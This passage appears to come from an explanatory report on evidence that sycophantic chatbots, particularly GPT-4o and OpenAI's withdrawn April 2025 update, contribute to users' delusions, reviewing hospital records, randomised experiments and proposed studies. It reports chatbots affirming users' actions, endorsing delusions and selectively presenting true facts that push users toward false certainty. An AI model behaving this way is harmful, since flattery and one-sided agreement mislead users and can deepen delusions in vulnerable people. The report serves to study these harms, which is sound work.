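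OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and chose to rely on the users' approval. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release.

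The episode is strong evidence of failure in live use, because OpenAI itself described the behaviour and withdrew the model. It did not report whether anyone came to harm. The update lasted only about five days, so it cannot directly explain delusions that began in July. GPT-4o's longer history matters more, because OpenAI released the model in May 2024 and even its other versions endorsed delusions far more often than GPT-4 Turbo in *DelusionEval*. ChatGPT also began drawing on users' earlier chats in April 2025, and kept doing so after the model was withdrawn. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

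### Does the timing point to GPT-4o?

At Vanderbilt, 24 of the 28 documented cases came after GPT-4o's release. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* highlights this and describes GPT-4o as more sycophantic. But far more people were using ChatGPT by then. It had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 200 million in August 2024, according to figures reported by Willison (2024). Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025) puts the number at 500 million in March 2025 and 700 million that August.

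The Vanderbilt records include four cases from the 17 or so months before GPT-4o's release and 24 from the 23 or so months after it, so the monthly rate rose between fourfold and fivefold. ChatGPT averaged no more than about 100 million weekly users in the earlier period and roughly 500 million in the later one, so use rose about fivefold. By this rough calculation, growth in use could account for the whole increase in cases.

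This doesn't rule out GPT-4o as a cause, because the estimate is very imprecise. With only four early cases, the true increase could plausibly be anything from under twofold to about thirteenfold. Use among patients in Nashville may also have grown more slowly than use worldwide, in which case growth in use would explain only part of the rise.

Most of the dated reports from the Human Line Project put the onset of harm between April and September 2025, which fits GPT-4o being responsible better than it fits growing use alone. If growing use were the whole explanation, the number of people whose harm began each month should have kept climbing through the end of the year, whereas if GPT-4o were responsible, it should have fallen after August, when GPT-5 became the default.

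However, some of the fall may be due to when the data ended, because people often take time to recognise and report a delusion. The median length of symptoms was four months, and the analysis stopped at reports from early February 2026, so someone whose delusion began in November might still have believed it at that point.

Growing awareness of chatbot delusions makes both sets of records harder to interpret. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) includes a timeline of public knowledge about GPT-4o's sycophancy, which cites articles on chatbot delusions in Rolling Stone, Wired, the Wall Street Journal and, on 13 June 2025, the New York Times. A psychiatrist who had read one of these articles would be more likely to ask a patient about ChatGPT and write down the answer.

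Harmless mentions of chatbots in the same hospital records could help separate these explanations. Growing use should increase harmless and harmful mentions at about the same pace. If harmful mentions rose faster, either the models or the clinicians' habits would have changed, and researchers would need chat logs to tell which. There are too few donated logs for that. Moore and colleagues had too little data to establish any difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5, and found that GPT-5 still showed sycophancy and delusions.

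The timing is consistent with GPT-4o having contributed, but it is weak evidence that it did. Experiments can avoid this problem because researchers decide who gets which replies.

### Experiments on sycophancy

The best-known experiments appeared in *Science* in March 2026. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 models, including the now-retired GPT-4o, with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

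The team then randomly assigned 2,405 American adults to sycophantic replies, which endorsed what they had done, or to replies that disapproved of it. In two experiments, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read one reply. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Afterwards, they rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship.

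| Experiment | Participants | Change in feeling "in the right" | Change in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

These are differences between the average ratings of the sycophantic and disapproving groups. The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had settled views about them, but they were still clear. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. Telling people that the reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not protect them from its influence. Participants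 also preferred the sycophantic replies and were more willing to use the AI again after receiving them.

This is good evidence that a chatbot's agreement can change what people think about their own lives. It is less clear how much of the difference is harm. The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore come from disapproving replies that made people more self-critical.

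*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) is more relevant to delusion because it concerns beliefs that can be checked. Participants tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. Suppose the rule is "any three rising numbers" and someone guesses "rising even numbers". Examples such as 4, 6, 8 fit both, so seeing only those will make the person more confident in the wrong answer. A popular chatbot with its default behaviour had much the same effect as supplying confirming examples, raising people's confidence without bringing them closer to the actual rule.

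The same process could occur even if the chatbot made only true statements. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* presents a mathematical model in which a chatbot can lead even a perfectly logical user to become certain of something false. In the model, preventing the chatbot from stating falsehoods reduces the problem but does not remove it.

As a simplified example, suppose a user gives a strange belief a 1% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 99. The chatbot then selects ten true facts, each of which would be twice as likely to turn up if the belief were right. If the user treats them as separate facts that nobody selected, the odds double ten times, to 1,024 to 99. The user is now 91% sure, though the chatbot never stated anything false. The mathematical model shows that sycophancy could cause a spiral, which is the first level of evidence, but it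 contains no patient data.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a longer experiment, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

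The differences between the randomised groups were small. With time spent held constant, people who used voice were less lonely than those who used text, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a 1-to-4 scale, and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, by 0.07 to 0.11 points on a 1-to-5 scale. Personal conversations made people lonelier than open-ended ones did (by 0.03 points) but less dependent (by 0.06 points). Holding time constant may have distorted these estimates a little, because the voices also led people to talk for longer.

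The trial is better known for finding that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and became more dependent on the chatbot. The link was strongest for dependence (regression coefficient 0.10, compared with 0.03 for loneliness).

However, the team did not assign people to heavy or light use, so this part of the study was not an experiment. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but the team warned that holidays or the season could explain this.

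"Heavy use" in the study was also much lighter than in psychiatrists' case reports, where some patients chatted for hours at night. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. A companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), analysed more than three million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content. If harm is concentrated in the same few people, it would barely change an average over 981 volunteers.

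None of these experiments measured psychosis, suicidal thoughts or hospital admissions. The extra certainty that Cheng and colleagues found would become a delusion only if it lasted beyond the conversation, grew with repetition, spread from a quarrel to a belief about reality, and persisted despite objections from family and friends. Each step is plausible, and the donated logs contain sequences that resemble this progression, but no experiment has tested all of it. The gap between loneliness and suicide is at least as large.

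### Studies that could decide

To estimate how often chatbots contribute to harm, researchers need to know the risk of harm among users and among similar people who used a safer chatbot or none. Lawsuits over drugs and chemicals compare the same kinds of risk in the ratio *R*. The Vanderbilt and Danish counts and the Human Line Project's reports don't give the risk for the comparison group, so they can't show how often chatbots contribute to harm.

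Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues propose that clinicians send in brief reports of suspected cases and invite patients to donate their chats. Researchers would link these to health records of admissions, detention under mental health law, medication changes and self-harm, so they could follow what happened to each patient after the conversations.

A smaller study of this kind is under way at UCSF, which is inviting patients at its psychiatric clinics to submit their chat logs. Sarma's team will compare the logs with what it knows about the patients' mental health, looking for signs of depression, mania or psychosis in how they write. The study should be able to establish the order of events much better than the case reports could. But if every participant is a psychiatric patient, it won't show how often similar conversations leave other people unharmed.

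None of the studies of donated logs or hospital notes has had a matched comparison group. Researchers could recruit people with a first psychotic episode and similar people without one, then compare the chatbot conversations both groups had before the first group became ill. A health service that covers a whole region would make it easier to find both groups. The Danish psychiatric services whose notes Østergaard's team searched serve about 1.4 million residents, according to PsyPost.

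**Adverse-event reporting.** Drug regulators collect reports from doctors and patients who suspect that a medicine has caused harm. Olisaeloka and colleagues propose a similar system for chatbots as part of monitoring after release. Each report would need to include the product, model version and date, so that a cluster of cases after an update would be easy to spot. Such reports can reveal a new danger quickly, but they are subject to detection bias and can't show by themselves how often harm occurs. The system is still only a proposal, and the closest substitute is the Human Line Project's form.

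**Experiments with volunteers.** Østergaard has called for case reports, interviews with patients, and experiments that measure volunteers' thoughts, mood and brain activity while they talk to a chatbot. Clinicians and researchers have since published case reports and interviews. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues suggest supervised experiments that vary how sycophantic the chatbot is. After each chat, participants would report how certain they were of their belief, whether they would consider evidence against it, and how strongly they wanted to continue. Researchers would also track their sleep that night, and could stop the study early if someone began to deteriorate. These outcomes are much closer to psychosis than a rating of who was right in a quarrel.

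Only the companies can run an experiment large enough to detect rare and severe harm. A company could give a less sycophantic model to a random half of consenting users in March and to the rest in June, then compare the two groups' hospital admissions over those three months. Suppose 40 in every 100,000 people with the old model were admitted with psychosis, compared with 34 with the new one. The company would estimate that the old model had caused six more admissions per 100,000 people than the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, it would need about 1.6 million people in each group. Together, the two groups would make up under 0.3% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

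The April 2025 update could not serve this purpose, because OpenAI gave it to everyone within about a day and withdrew it just as quickly. The company does run A/B tests on smaller groups before many releases. In the tests before that update, it recorded which version people preferred and how they used it, and the sycophantic version did well.
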